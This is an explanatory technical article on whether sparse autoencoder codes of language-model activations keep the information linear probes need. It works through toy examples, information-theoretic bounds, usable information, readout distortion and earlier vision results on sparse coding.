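# Do sparse autoencoder features keep the information a classifier needs?

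## What is a sparse autoencoder, and what does a classifier read from it?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on a larger network's internal signals to see what the larger network represents. It converts the vector of numbers at one point in the larger network's computation into a much longer vector in which nearly every entry is zero. Researchers hope that each non-zero entry stands for something a person can name. Peng, Movva and colleagues recount in *Position* (2026) that in early work on a one-layer language model, some entries responded to Arabic text and others to citations in scientific papers.

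To detect a property of a text from a model's internals, such as whether a tweet is happy, one can train a classifier on the original vector or on the sparse one. The sparse one is attractive because people can inspect it. If a classifier uses only a handful of named entries, its user can see what its prediction is based on, which is hard to do with thousands of unlabelled coordinates.

The comparison also tests the autoencoder itself. Nobody has a list of the concepts a language model uses, so nobody can check an SAE against one directly. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues therefore argued in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) that SAEs should be tested on real tasks, and they chose classification. If a simple classifier can predict a label from the original vector but not from the sparse one, the SAE has lost information that the network had. Success with the sparse vector is weaker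 evidence about the SAE. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues point out in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) that a good predictor may not be a variable the model itself uses.

### Activations and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token is represented by a vector of numbers called its activation, written x. In layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, x has 2,304 entries, according to *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026). Many studies of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) take x from the residual stream, a running total that each layer reads from and adds its output to.

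Single entries of x are hard to interpret because one entry often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers tend to look for directions in activation space. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a concept the network represents (a "feature") corresponds to one direction, and an activation is roughly a weighted sum of the directions of the features present. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat this hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others.

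A network can store more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed how this works in *Toy Models of Superposition*. A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore give each of many features its own direction with only a little interference, meaning that one active feature looks like slight activity in others. This interference seldom does harm if features are rarely active together. In one experiment, they trained a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored only the two most important. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon.

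Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through a case small enough to check by hand. Two independent features, each equal to 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, share a single number:

h = f₁ − f₂

One way to recover the two features is to take the positive part of h as the first and the positive part of −h as the second. This fails only when both features are on at once, which happens with probability p². It recovers a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, or about 0.99 when p is 0.01. The best linear estimate recovers exactly half, however rare the features are. But deciding whether a feature is on is easier than estimating its value. The rule "the first feature is on if h exceeds one half" is a linear classifier, and it too errs only when both features are on. So superposition alone need not stop a simple classifier from working on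 raw activations.

The idea that large language models store their features this way is still a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues note that entries with several meanings can arise from other causes, and that methods like SAEs can find interpretable directions even without superposition.

Peng and colleagues point out that a body of text may span a great many concepts while a single sentence contains very few. A natural format for such data is therefore a sparse code, a long vector with one entry for each concept and nearly all entries zero for any given input.

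### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE has two parts. The encoder multiplies the activation by a matrix, adds a bias, and applies a function σ that sets most of the results to zero. The decoder multiplies what is left by a second matrix and adds another bias:

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The vector z is the code, and each of its entries is a latent. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) uses the word "latent" because it leaves open whether an entry matches a feature of the network, and this section uses it for the same reason. Each latent has one column of W_dec, which is a direction in activation space, and these directions together form the dictionary. The reconstruction x̂ is the sum of a few dictionary directions, each scaled by its latent, plus the fixed bias. The error term, e = x − x̂, is the part of x that the reconstruction misses.

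Training adjusts the matrices and biases to make the following quantity small on average over a large collection of activations:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(z)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second grows with the amount of activity in the code, and λ sets the trade-off between lower error and a sparser code. The SAE learns from activations without labels, so any usefulness its code has for a particular classification task is a by-product of training.

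SAE designs differ mainly in σ and in S:

- A ReLU encoder replaces negative values with zero, and S is the L1 norm, the sum of the latents' absolute values. As Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, explain, this penalty has the side effect of shrinking every active latent towards zero.
- A TopK encoder keeps the k largest values for each input and zeroes the others. It fixes the sparsity directly, so the loss needs no penalty term.
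- A BatchTopK encoder, which Bussmann, Leask and Nanda introduced in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), keeps the n × k largest values across a batch of n inputs, so that some inputs can use more latents than others; after training, a fixed threshold takes over. In one of their SAEs the count ran from a single latent on some inputs to more than 80 on others.
- A JumpReLU encoder gives each latent its own learned threshold, passes values above it unchanged and outputs zero below it. Its penalty is on the number of active latents.

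Suppose the matrix step yields 3.0, 0.4, −1.2 and 2.1 for four latents. ReLU turns these into 3.0, 0.4, 0 and 2.1. TopK with k = 2 gives 3.0, 0, 0 and 2.1, and so does JumpReLU if every threshold is 0.5. The discarded 0.4 may have been noise, in which case the code is cleaner without it, or it may have been weak evidence for some label.

Realistic SAEs are far larger. The Gemma Scope collection has more than 400 of them, trained on Google's Gemma 2 models, with widths (numbers of latents) from about 16,000 to about 1 million. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), its successor for the Gemma 3 models, covers the same range of widths, with a target L0 (the average number of non-zero latents per input) between 10 and 150. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4. The code is very sparse even at the smallest of these widths. With 16,384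 latents and an L0 of 100, about 0.6% of its entries are non-zero.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's internal vectors. The usual choice is logistic regression, which multiplies each entry of a vector v by a weight, adds everything up with a bias b, and squeezes the total into a probability:

P(label = 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·v + b)))

Fitting means choosing the weights w and the bias so that the probabilities agree with the labels of the training examples. Where weights greatly outnumber examples, many different choices fit the training set perfectly and most of them generalise badly. Kantamneni and colleagues train on at most 1,024 texts in their standard setting, while one of their SAEs has about 131,000 latents. The standard remedy is regularisation, an extra cost on large weights. L2 regularisation charges for the sum of the squared weights,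 which keeps them all small but rarely makes any exactly zero. L1 regularisation charges for the sum of their absolute values and drives many of them to exactly zero, so the probe ends up using only some of its inputs. Kantamneni and colleagues use L2 for logistic regression on raw activations and L1 on SAE codes. (The L1 penalty in a ReLU autoencoder's loss is a separate matter. It acts on the code, whereas this one acts on the probe's weights.)

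A full-dictionary probe can use every latent, while a k-sparse probe can use only k latents chosen beforehand. Kantamneni and colleagues choose the latents whose average value differs most between positive and negative training examples. This k is unrelated to the k of a TopK encoder. Gao and colleagues use k = 1. For each of 61 classification tasks, they fit a separate probe to every latent and record the best result.

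Researchers often score a probe by its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. If three positives score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two negatives score 0.6 and 0.2, the positive scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. Random scoring gives about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC does not depend on the cut-off between "yes" and "no".

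### From a sentence to a label

One task that Kantamneni and colleagues assembled is to tell whether an English sentence contains the phrase "living room". Given the sentence "She left her keys in the living room", the language model Gemma-2-9B splits it into tokens and processes them. The experimenter keeps the last token's activation at layer 20, which can contain information from the whole sentence. This activation, x, is a vector of a few thousand numbers. An SAE from Gemma Scope encodes it as z, which has about 131,000 latents, of which 114 are non-zero on an average input. The experimenter has already used the training sentences to select eight latents. The probe weights those eight values, adds them up and returns a probability. If the probability is above one half, the predicted label is "yes".

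To inspect the eight latents, Kantamneni and colleagues had a language model describe each one from texts that activate it. One description was "mentions of living rooms", and another was "objects and materials related to scientific experiments". The second gives the user good reason to suspect that the latent reflects an accident of the training set. The user could not get this hint from the weights of a probe on x alone.

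### Four vectors and three kinds of loss

The path from text to label offers four vectors on which to train a probe: the raw activation x, the code z, the reconstruction x̂ and the error term e. Simple algebra ties them together. Since x = x̂ + e, the weighted sum that a probe computes on x splits exactly into a part from the reconstruction and a part from the error:

w·x = w·x̂ + w·e

And since the decoder is linear, any weighted sum of the entries of x̂ is also a weighted sum of the latents, plus a constant:

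w·x̂ = (W_decᵀ w)·z + w·b_dec

A probe on the full dictionary of latents, z, could in principle read whatever a linear probe can read from the reconstruction x̂, given enough data to find the weights. The converse does not hold, because a probe on z has a separate weight for every latent and so has far more freedom. If a probe can read a label from the error e, the reconstruction omitted some evidence about that label, though the code may still hold that evidence in another form.

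A probe may do worse on z than on x for three reasons. One is that the encoder has lost the information by giving the same code to inputs with different labels, which no classifier can then separate. In the example above, the faint 0.4 is lost this way if it falls below the threshold and no other latent carries the same signal.

The information may instead be present in a form that a linear probe cannot read. Suppose the label is "yes" when exactly one of two latents is on. No weighted sum with a single cut-off captures that rule, though a small neural network learns it easily, so Shi and colleagues warn against treating a low linear-probe score as proof that a feature is absent. Encoding can also make a label easier for a linear probe to read, even though it cannot add information. Suppose the shared number is h = f₁ − f₂ and the label is "at least one of the two features is on". The positives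 lie on both sides of the negatives, at 1 and −1, and a linear probe on h scores an AUC of 0.5. If the code consists of the positive part of h and the positive part of −h, a probe that adds the two latents is right except when both features are on.

Finally, the information may be linearly readable but spread over many latents, so that a full-dictionary probe succeeds where a k-sparse probe fails. Barez and colleagues give the example of a latent for words that start with S, which may not fire on "short" because a more specific latent for that word fires instead. The code still contains the first letter, but a probe needs both latents to detect it, and many more if other words have their own latents. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore caution against equating an inactive latent with absent information. This spreading matters little to someone who only wants an accurate classifier, but it is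 a problem for someone who wants one with only a few inputs to inspect.

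## Can a code reconstruct well and still lose the label?

It can, and an activation with two entries is enough to show it. Let a and b be independent, each equal to 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the activation be

x = (10a, b)

The total variance of x is 101, of which a contributes 100 and b contributes 1. In this example, the SAE has two latents, no biases, and the dictionary directions (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and it can use only one latent per input. When a is 1, the first latent takes the value 10, and when a is −1, the second one does. The reconstruction is (10a, 0), which explains 100/101 of the variance, or about 99%. No other pair of directions would do better under these rules. However, the code z is the same whether b is 1 or −1, so a classifier can predict b perfectly from x but no better than chance from z.

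A higher reconstruction score would not help. If we replace 10 with 100, the same SAE explains 99.99% of the variance and still loses b completely. Squared error penalizes an omission according to how far it moves the activation, and a label may depend on something that hardly moves it. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a follow-up to the work of Kantamneni and colleagues, similarly warns, based on experiments, that reconstruction loss may be a poor proxy for the tasks people care about.

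### What an encoder cannot add

The encoder computes z from x alone, and the decoder computes x̂ from z alone. Whatever either vector reveals about a label Y must therefore have been in x. Information theory makes this precise with mutual information, I(Y;X), the average number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. (Capital letters stand for the random quantities.) Someone who knows x learns nothing new from z, so

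I(Y;X) = I(Y;X,Z) = I(Y;Z) + I(Y;X|Z)

The last term is what x still reveals about the label to someone who already has z. It cannot be negative. Repeating the argument for the decoder gives the data-processing inequality:

I(Y;X) ≥ I(Y;Z) ≥ I(Y;X̂)

For the label b and the two-latent SAE, the three quantities are 1, 0 and 0 bits.

The user of a classifier cares about errors more than bits, and a parallel result holds for errors. Liu, Zhang and Xiong (2019), in *On The Classification-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff*, proved it while studying image restoration. For each possible activation, let

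m(x) = P(Y = 1, X = x) − P(Y = 0, X = x)

The best possible classifier predicts "yes" where m is positive and "no" where it is negative. Its error rate, known as the Bayes error, is ½ − ½ Σ|m(x)|. When an encoder gives several activations the same code, their values of m add up. This raises the error only if some of the values have opposite signs, because those values partly cancel and the sum of absolute values shrinks.

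In the example, the activations (10, 1) and (10, −1) share a code. For the label b, their values of m are ¼ and −¼, which cancel, so the Bayes error rises from 0 to ½. For the label a, both values are ¼, so the error remains 0. As Liu and colleagues also point out, an encoder can discard a lot of information without increasing a particular classifier's error. It only has to avoid merging activations whose most likely labels differ.

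*On Convergence of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers over Feature Transformations* (Rimanic, Renggli and colleagues, 2020) calls a transformation δ-safe if it raises the Bayes error by at most δ. One of its examples applies to ReLU encoders. Keeping only the positive part or only the negative part of a number can raise the Bayes error by as much as ½, but keeping both parts as separate entries doesn't raise it at all. The two-latent SAE preserves a for this reason, since its directions form an opposed pair. The paper also shows that a transformation that loses Δ bits about the label raises the Bayes error by at most √(Δ ln 2 / 2), so losing 0.01 bits raises it by at most about six percentage points. The converse doesn't hold, because a transformation can lose information about the label without raising the Bayes error. For example, a function that outputs only the more likely label for each x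 discards everything about how confident to be, but leaves the Bayes error unchanged.

These inequalities apply only if z is computed from the same x that the other classifier reads. If one probe sees the last token's activation and the other sees codes pooled over the whole text, the pooled codes may well hold more information about the label. The inequalities also describe the best possible classifier, which is not available in practice. Rimanic and colleagues studied classifiers that label a point by its nearest neighbours in the training set. Their bound on the extra error has one part that shrinks with more training data and another, due to the transformation, that does not. The raw input is therefore the better choice with unlimited data, but they found that with limited data the better geometry of a transformed space usually outweighed the loss.

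### Why linear probes need not follow the same order

A common argument goes further and claims that a probe on the latents can learn only a subset of what a linear probe on x can learn, because the code holds no more information than the activation and an SAE is more or less linear. Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels gave a version of this argument in *SAE Probing*, the blog post that they later expanded into *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They wrote that, "naively", a standard linear probe should always do at least as well on the training distribution, since SAEs "just learn a linear decomposition of model activations".

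The SAE's decoder is linear, but its encoder is not. Suppose the SAE has four latents instead of two, still with only one active at a time, and each latent's dictionary direction points at one of the four possible activations. To encode (10, 1), the encoder takes the dot product of x with each direction (scaled to length 1). The matching direction scores 10.05, and the next highest, the direction of (10, −1), scores 9.85. A TopK encoder with k = 1 keeps only the highest-scoring latent, and the reconstruction is exact. The position of the code's one non-zero entry identifies the point, so a linear probe can read off any label that depends only on a and b.

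A linear probe on x does no better than chance when the label is "a and b agree", meaning ab = 1. The positives are (10, 1) and (−10, −1), and the negatives are (10, −1) and (−10, 1), so each pair is symmetric about the origin. Ignoring the bias, any weights give the positives scores of p and −p and the negatives scores of q and −q. If p is larger in size than q, one positive scores above both negatives and the other scores below both, and the reverse holds if q is larger. The AUC is therefore 0.5 in every case, including ties. On the four-latent code, a probe that puts a weight of 1 on the two latents for the agreeing points has an AUC of 1.

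So the subset claim is false in general, but it would be true of a linear encoder. It is also true among inputs that activate the same latents, because each latent is then a fixed weighted sum of the entries of x plus a constant, which makes a probe on z a linear probe on x. Any advantage of a probe on z over one on x must therefore come from changes in which latents are active. These changes help little when the label already lies along a clear direction in x and there is plenty of training data.

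Because the decoder is linear, a linear probe on the code z can in principle do at least as well as one on the reconstruction x̂. But a probe on x̂ need not do worse than one on the raw activation x. Suppose an SAE has a single latent that points at (10, 1), with a JumpReLU threshold of 10. The latent fires only on that point, and every other input becomes zero. This SAE reconstructs its inputs poorly, but a linear probe on its reconstruction has an AUC of 0.75 for ab, compared with 0.5 on the raw activation.

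Four latents can also have the directions (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), with two allowed to be active at once, one for a and one for b. This reconstruction is also exact. The table compares the three codes with the raw activation.

| | Raw x | Two latents | Four latents, one per point | Four latents, one per value of a or b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | – | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Variance explained | – | 99% | 100% | 100% |
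| AUC for b, linear probe | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| AUC for b, best single entry | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| AUC for ab, linear probe | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Both four-latent codes reconstruct perfectly, so both contain all the information, but they differ in what a probe can easily read. With one latent per point, a probe can read ab, but b is spread over two latents. With separate latents for a and b, a single latent gives b, but no linear probe can recover ab. A sparsity penalty favours the code with one latent per point because it halves L0. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes the same effect in SAEs for real models. If colour and shape often occur together, the SAE can use one fewer active latent by representing "red triangle" instead of "red" and "triangle".

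Even with a fixed dictionary, the code can depend on the encoder. If the two four-latent dictionaries are merged into one of eight, two encoders that each use at most two latents per activation can reconstruct every activation exactly and still give a probe different codes. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves more generally that, for some dictionaries, an encoder can be replaced with another that meets the same limits on active latents and reconstruction error but activates different latents on some inputs. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) notes that many codes are consistent with the same activation, so recovering the right one takes an extra principle such as sparsity. Compressed sensing studies when sparsity is enough.

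Giving every point its own latent does not scale, because n binary features have 2ⁿ combinations. Twenty features would already need over a million latents, roughly the width of the largest SAEs in Gemma Scope. Gao and colleagues mention the extreme case of an infinitely wide autoencoder with one active latent, which reconstructs perfectly but has no structure. A probe on such a code is a lookup table, so it learns nothing about a point whose latent never fired in training.

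This also limits what we can infer from a successful probe on a wide code. According to *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026), a sufficiently wide nonlinear expansion of an input makes almost any smooth function of it linearly readable, whether or not the representation is organised around that function. A failed probe can mislead too, because superposition can stop a linear probe from reading a representation that is linear in its underlying factors.

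The two codes with an L0 of 1 also differ in how many bits it takes to send them. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) treats an SAE as lossy compression, with squared error as the distortion and the number of active latents as the rate, a measure of how much data it takes to send the code. Both codes have the same rate by this measure. But identifying the active latent takes one bit when there are two latents and two bits when there are four, and the second bit is b.

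The difference is far larger at realistic widths. There are about 2¹³⁰⁰ ways to choose 114 active latents out of 131,000, so the choice alone could carry up to about 1,300 bits, before counting the latents' values. Kantamneni and Engels suggested that SAE probes fall short partly because an SAE squeezes a space of roughly 3,500 dimensions into about 100 active latents. They may be right that information is lost, but the count of active latents is a poor argument for it, because the set of active latents changes with each input. A code this wide has plenty of capacity, so whether it keeps a label depends on whether training uses that capacity for the evidence the label needs.

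### Information relative to a class of classifiers

Mutual information cannot express the difference between the last two columns of the table. The label ab has one bit of mutual information with x and one bit with each of the exact codes. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure that can. They begin by fixing a family V of allowed predictors, for instance all logistic regressions. A predictor f sees x and assigns a probability to each possible label. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average log loss that the family can achieve:

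H_V(Y|X) = inf over f in V of E[−log f[x](y)]

Let H_V(Y|∅) be the corresponding loss when the predictor receives no input. Usable information is the improvement:

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X)

If V contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information. If V contains linear regressions with a fixed amount of Gaussian noise, it is R² multiplied by the variance of the target, up to a choice of units. Xu and colleagues also require that V always let a predictor ignore its input, so that extra input never counts as harmful.

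When the classifier family is logistic regression, x has no usable information about ab, because no symmetric pair of scores has a lower average log loss than a constant answer of one half. The code with one latent per point has one bit of usable information about ab. For b, x has one bit but the two-latent code has none.

Computation can therefore raise usable information. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with encryption. An encrypted message has as much mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text, because unlimited computation could recover one from the other, but a normal reader can't use that information until someone decrypts the message. They describe this increase as a violation of the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024), which applies the measure to datasets, says there is no violation, since a transformation only makes existing information easier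 to use and creates none. The second description seems better, because the inequality applies to mutual information and not to what a restricted family of classifiers can use.

The choice of classifier family also separates the three kinds of loss described earlier. Usable information measures whether the code contains the label at all when every classifier is allowed, linear decodability when the family is linear probes on the full dictionary, and concentration when it is linear probes on k latents. In the column for one latent per point, a linear probe on the full dictionary predicts b perfectly, but a probe limited to one latent does much worse.

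An SAE can both lose and add usable information. If the activation x gains a third, fainter number, making it (10a, b, 0.1c), and the four latents still represent only the combinations of a and b, the code loses c but makes ab linearly readable. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) handles such cases by measuring how much usable information each of two representations adds to the other. It counts them as equivalent for a given label and classifier family only if both amounts are zero. Representations that differ for a rigid classifier may therefore be equivalent for a more flexible one. A small neural network, for example, could easily compute ab from x.

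They also show that two representations with the same information about an input have the same information about every label computed from it. An SAE with zero reconstruction error would therefore lose no label. As the two-latent code shows, this guarantee does not weaken gradually as the error grows from zero.

Usable information is defined by the best predictor for the true distribution, but a researcher has only a sample of n examples. Xu and colleagues bound the resulting error by a term that grows with the complexity of the predictor family. For linear predictors with bounded inputs and weights, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. A full-dictionary probe on 131,000 latents belongs to a much larger family than a probe on a few thousand raw entries. If it scores badly after training on 1,024 texts, the code may lack usable information about the label, or there may have been too few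 texts to find the weights.

### Which linear readouts survive

The (10a, b) example is one activation and a handful of labels. Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, gives a general account for linear readouts, by which he means predictions from ridge regression: linear regression with an L2 penalty of strength λ on the weights. Stack n activations as the rows of a matrix X, and let y be a list of n target values, one for each row. The best ridge regression then predicts

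K_X y, where K_X = X(XᵀX + nλI)⁻¹Xᵀ

The matrix K_X depends on the activations and on λ but not on y. It turns any list of targets into the predictions of the probe that best fits them. Comparing K_X with the same matrix for the reconstructions, K_X̂, therefore compares every linear readout at once. Deshpande defines the distortion of a target as the squared change in its predictions after one refits the probe:

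d(y) = ‖K_X y − K_X̂ y‖²

In the example, let λ be 1 and let X contain the four possible activations. Ridge regression on x predicts 100/101 of a but only half of b, because the penalty shrinks the prediction from the smaller entry more. Ridge regression on the two-latent reconstruction predicts the same fraction of a but none of b. As a share of the target's squared length, the distortion is 0 for a and 0.25 for b.

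Deshpande proves that two reconstructions can have equal squared error and equal L0 but preserve different readouts. His construction has two examples, (1, 0) and (0, 1). One reconstruction stretches the first to (1.5, 0), and the other stretches the second to (0, 1.5). Both use the same dictionary and have a squared error of 0.25 and one active latent per example. With λ at 0.5, a target that singles out the first example has a distortion of 0.037 under the first reconstruction and none under the second. For a target that singles out the second example, the distortions are reversed. Averaged over all targets, the two reconstructions have the same distortion.

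That difference is mild because neither reconstruction destroys anything. The (10a, b) example shows a larger one. Suppose the active latent in the code with one latent per point is always 10% too small, the kind of shrinkage an L1 penalty causes. The reconstruction is then (9a, 0.9b), with an average squared error of 1.01. The two-latent code has the same L0 and a slightly lower error of 1.00. But the distortion of b is about 0.003 for the shrunken code and 0.25 for the two-latent code, which has lost b.

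Distortion measures disagreement with the probe on x, which is not always harmful. In Deshpande's construction, the stretched example moves the probe's prediction from 0.5 to 0.69 when the target is 1. This counts as distortion even though the new prediction is closer to the target. A low value means that readouts from x carry over to x̂, but a high value needs further checking to determine whether the change is harmful.

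To see how the two criteria allocate a limited budget, Deshpande drops sparsity and allows any reconstruction of rank r, meaning one confined to r directions of activation space. Let σᵢ² be the sum of squares of the activations along their i-th principal direction. Leaving that direction out costs

squared error: σᵢ²

readout distortion, summed over all targets equally: (σᵢ² / (σᵢ² + nλ))²

The readout cost levels off at 1. Once a direction is easy to read, further variance along it barely helps a probe. In the example with λ = 1, the normalised variance σᵢ²/(nλ) is 100 for a and 1 for b. Omitting a therefore adds 100 times as much squared error as omitting b, but only about four times as much readout cost (about 0.98 compared with 0.25).

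How much squared error undervalues the faint direction depends on the probe's penalty, λ. With λ at 0.01, the readout losses are almost equal, at 1.00 and 0.98. With λ at 100, they are 0.25 and 0.0001, a more uneven ratio than squared error gives. A probe with such a heavy penalty could hardly read b to begin with, so losing b makes little difference to its readout.

Both costs rise with variance, however, and so both put the directions in the same order. With room for only one direction, each criterion keeps a and drops b. Treating all targets equally does not rescue a faint one. To change the order, one has to say in advance that some targets matter more. In the example, b survives at the expense of a if its weight is at least 3.9 times as large. (Deshpande also turns the distortion into a training loss for SAEs.)

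The rank result is a simplification that need not hold for an SAE. For example, the code with one latent per point never has more than one active latent, yet its reconstructions span both dimensions. Deshpande concludes only that if an SAE trained to protect all readouts equally ends up favouring different directions, the cause must be something the simplification leaves out, such as the selection of active latents or a dictionary with more directions than dimensions.

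Good reconstruction offers some protection. Deshpande proves that the distortion cannot exceed a constant times the squared error, where the constant depends on λ and the size of the activations. In the example with λ = 1, the bound is 400 times the average squared error. For the two-latent code, the bound allows a total distortion of up to 400, but the actual distortion is 0.25. To guarantee a total below 0.01 with this bound, an SAE would have to explain more than 99.9999% of the variance.

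All these results concern linear readouts refitted to the reconstruction, not the network's own later layers, whose weights stay fixed. Deshpande shows that distortion is zero whenever the reconstruction is a rotated or reflected copy of the activations. For example, swapping the two entries, so that (10a, b) becomes (b, 10a), leaves the predictions of every refitted ridge probe unchanged. But the squared error is then twice the total variance, and a later layer trained with a in the first entry receives b instead. For this reason, Deshpande keeps squared error as a term in his training loss. Even low squared error does not guarantee that the later layers will work as before. Gao and colleagues caution that an autoencoder with any remaining error may miss the features that matter most for the network's behaviour.

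The results also do not apply to the code itself, because they compare x with x̂. Both exact four-latent codes have zero distortion, but a linear probe can recover ab from only one of them.

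## Did sparse codes help classifiers before language models?

Sparse coding is decades older than SAEs for language models, and computer-vision researchers spent years testing whether it helps classifiers. As Mairal, Bach and Ponce (2014) recount in *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing*, engineers had long described signals as weighted sums of a few elements from a fixed dictionary, such as a set of wavelets. In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field learned the dictionary from images instead. Given a dictionary D, sparse coding represents an image x by the code z that minimises

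½‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

This is essentially the loss of a ReLU autoencoder, but sparse coding has no encoder, so a computer has to search for the best z separately for each image, often over many steps. The elements that Olshausen and Field learned from natural images resembled the edge detectors of the visual cortex, which helped make sparse codes popular for recognising objects.

### Why people expected sparsity to help

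The main argument was that a nonlinear map into many dimensions can help a linear classifier, because classes that are tangled together in a few dimensions may become separable by a flat boundary. The code with one latent per point did this on a small scale by making the label ab linearly readable. *Learning, fast and slow* (2022), which discusses how animals learn, notes that the map can use random weights but must be nonlinear.

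Dasgupta and Tosh proved a general version in *Expressivity of expand-and-sparsify representations* (2020). They multiply an input with d entries by a random matrix to get m numbers, where m is much larger than d, then set the k largest to one and the rest to zero. If m is large enough, a weighted sum of the resulting entries can approximate any continuous function of the input. How large m must be depends on d and on how smooth the function is. *Algorithmic insights on continual learning from fruit flies* (2021) proves a related result for a set of examples with arbitrary labels. Under certain assumptions about the coding map, a linear classifier can fit these labels perfectly on the sparse codes, which is generally impossible in the original space.

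These proofs came long after sparse codes had become popular. They show that a wide nonlinear code can help, but not that sparsity is the reason. The empirical support was often thin. *Deep Sparse Coding for Invariant Multimodal Halle Berry Neurons* (2017), for example, cites earlier evidence that sparse representations are easier to separate linearly, and adds a two-dimensional plot in which the classes form separate clusters under its sparse model but overlap under an ordinary autoencoder. However, the two models differ in more than sparsity, and the plot doesn't measure classification accuracy.

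### The k-sparse autoencoder

In *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, Makhzani and Frey (2014) tried to isolate the effect of sparsity. They used the TopK design that Gao and colleagues later applied to GPT-4, with the same weight matrix in the encoder and the decoder. (Its k is not that of a k-sparse probe.)

Makhzani and Frey trained the autoencoder without labels on two image sets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and NORB (photographs of toys in five categories). They used 1,000 latents for MNIST and 4,000 for NORB. They then froze each autoencoder and trained logistic regression on its codes. For comparison, they did the same with autoencoders that don't cap the number of active latents, including a denoising autoencoder, which learns to rebuild an image from a corrupted copy, and a dropout autoencoder, which randomly switches off half its latents during training. The table gives the error rates.

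| Input to logistic regression | MNIST | NORB |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 7.20% | 23% |
| Denoising autoencoder | 1.95% | 9.5% |
| Dropout autoencoder | 1.80% | 10.1% |
| k-sparse autoencoder, high k | 1.54% (k = 40) | 10.4% (k = 200) |
| k-sparse autoencoder, medium k | 1.35% (k = 25) | 8.6% (k = 150) |
| k-sparse autoencoder, low k | 2.10% (k = 10) | 9.5% (k = 75) |

The medium setting did best on both. When k is high, each dictionary element tends to cover only a small local piece of the image, and a linear classifier cannot combine so many small pieces well. As k falls, the elements for MNIST become longer strokes. At k = 10, they cover so much of a digit that they no longer divide it into parts. A low k also interferes with training. Early on, a few latents each come to represent a group of images, and the others are never among the k largest, so training never updates them. Makhzani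 and Frey avoided these "dead" latents by starting with a k of 100 and lowering it gradually, to 15 for example, over the first half of training.

The results favour sparsity less clearly than they appear to in the table. Makhzani and Frey gave the classifier more than k active latents because it did slightly better with them. Their best MNIST result used the 75 largest latents from an autoencoder trained with k = 25, and their best NORB result used the 300 largest from one trained with k = 150. Sparsity also accounts for little of the improvement over pixels. On MNIST, an autoencoder trained with both dropout and denoising reduced the error by 5.6 percentage points, to 1.60%, while the best k-sparse code reduced it by 5.85 points. The difference almost vanished when Makhzani and Frey adjusted the encoders using labels, which gave MNIST errors of 1.08% for the single-layer k-sparse network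 and 1.05% for the dropout network.

### Sparse codes against dense ones

Three years earlier, Rigamonti, Brown and Lepetit (2011) wrote in *Are Sparse Representations Really Relevant for Image Classification?* that they knew of no empirical study showing that sparse representations give better recognition than dense ones. They compared the two on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and Caltech-101, which has larger images and 101 categories. Their system slides a bank of small filters over an image and records how strongly each filter responds at each position. It then uses either these dense responses or a sparse code that rebuilds the image from the same filters. The remaining steps, including pooling over neighbouring positions and the final classifier, are the same for both.

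The dense responses did at least as well, whether the filters were learned, designed by hand or random. On CIFAR-10 images with a trace of noise, dense responses gave an accuracy of 69.4%. Accuracy was 67.1% when 58% of the code's entries were non-zero, and 54.4% when 11% were. Sparsity was useful at an earlier stage, though. Filters learned with a sparsity penalty worked better than random ones even when the system used their dense responses. (The filters came from unlabelled images. Training a dictionary with labels is a different approach.)

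Sparse codes did better when every pixel contained strong random noise, scoring 63.5% against 60.3%. They did worse when the noise was one to three random lines across the image, scoring 33.5% against 35.2%, and the sparsest codes fell to 15.1%. Rigamonti and colleagues explain that the sparse code is concentrated around the lines and omits informative parts of the image. The two-latent code for (10a, b) failed in the same way, using its one active latent for whatever changed the input most.

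They also compared two ways of computing the sparse code: gradient descent and a greedy method called matching pursuit. At the same sparsity, both reconstructed the images about equally well, but classification was much less accurate with the matching pursuit codes. They suggest that matching pursuit captures details specific to each image, which makes the codes for images of the same class less similar.

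### The encoder matters more than the dictionary

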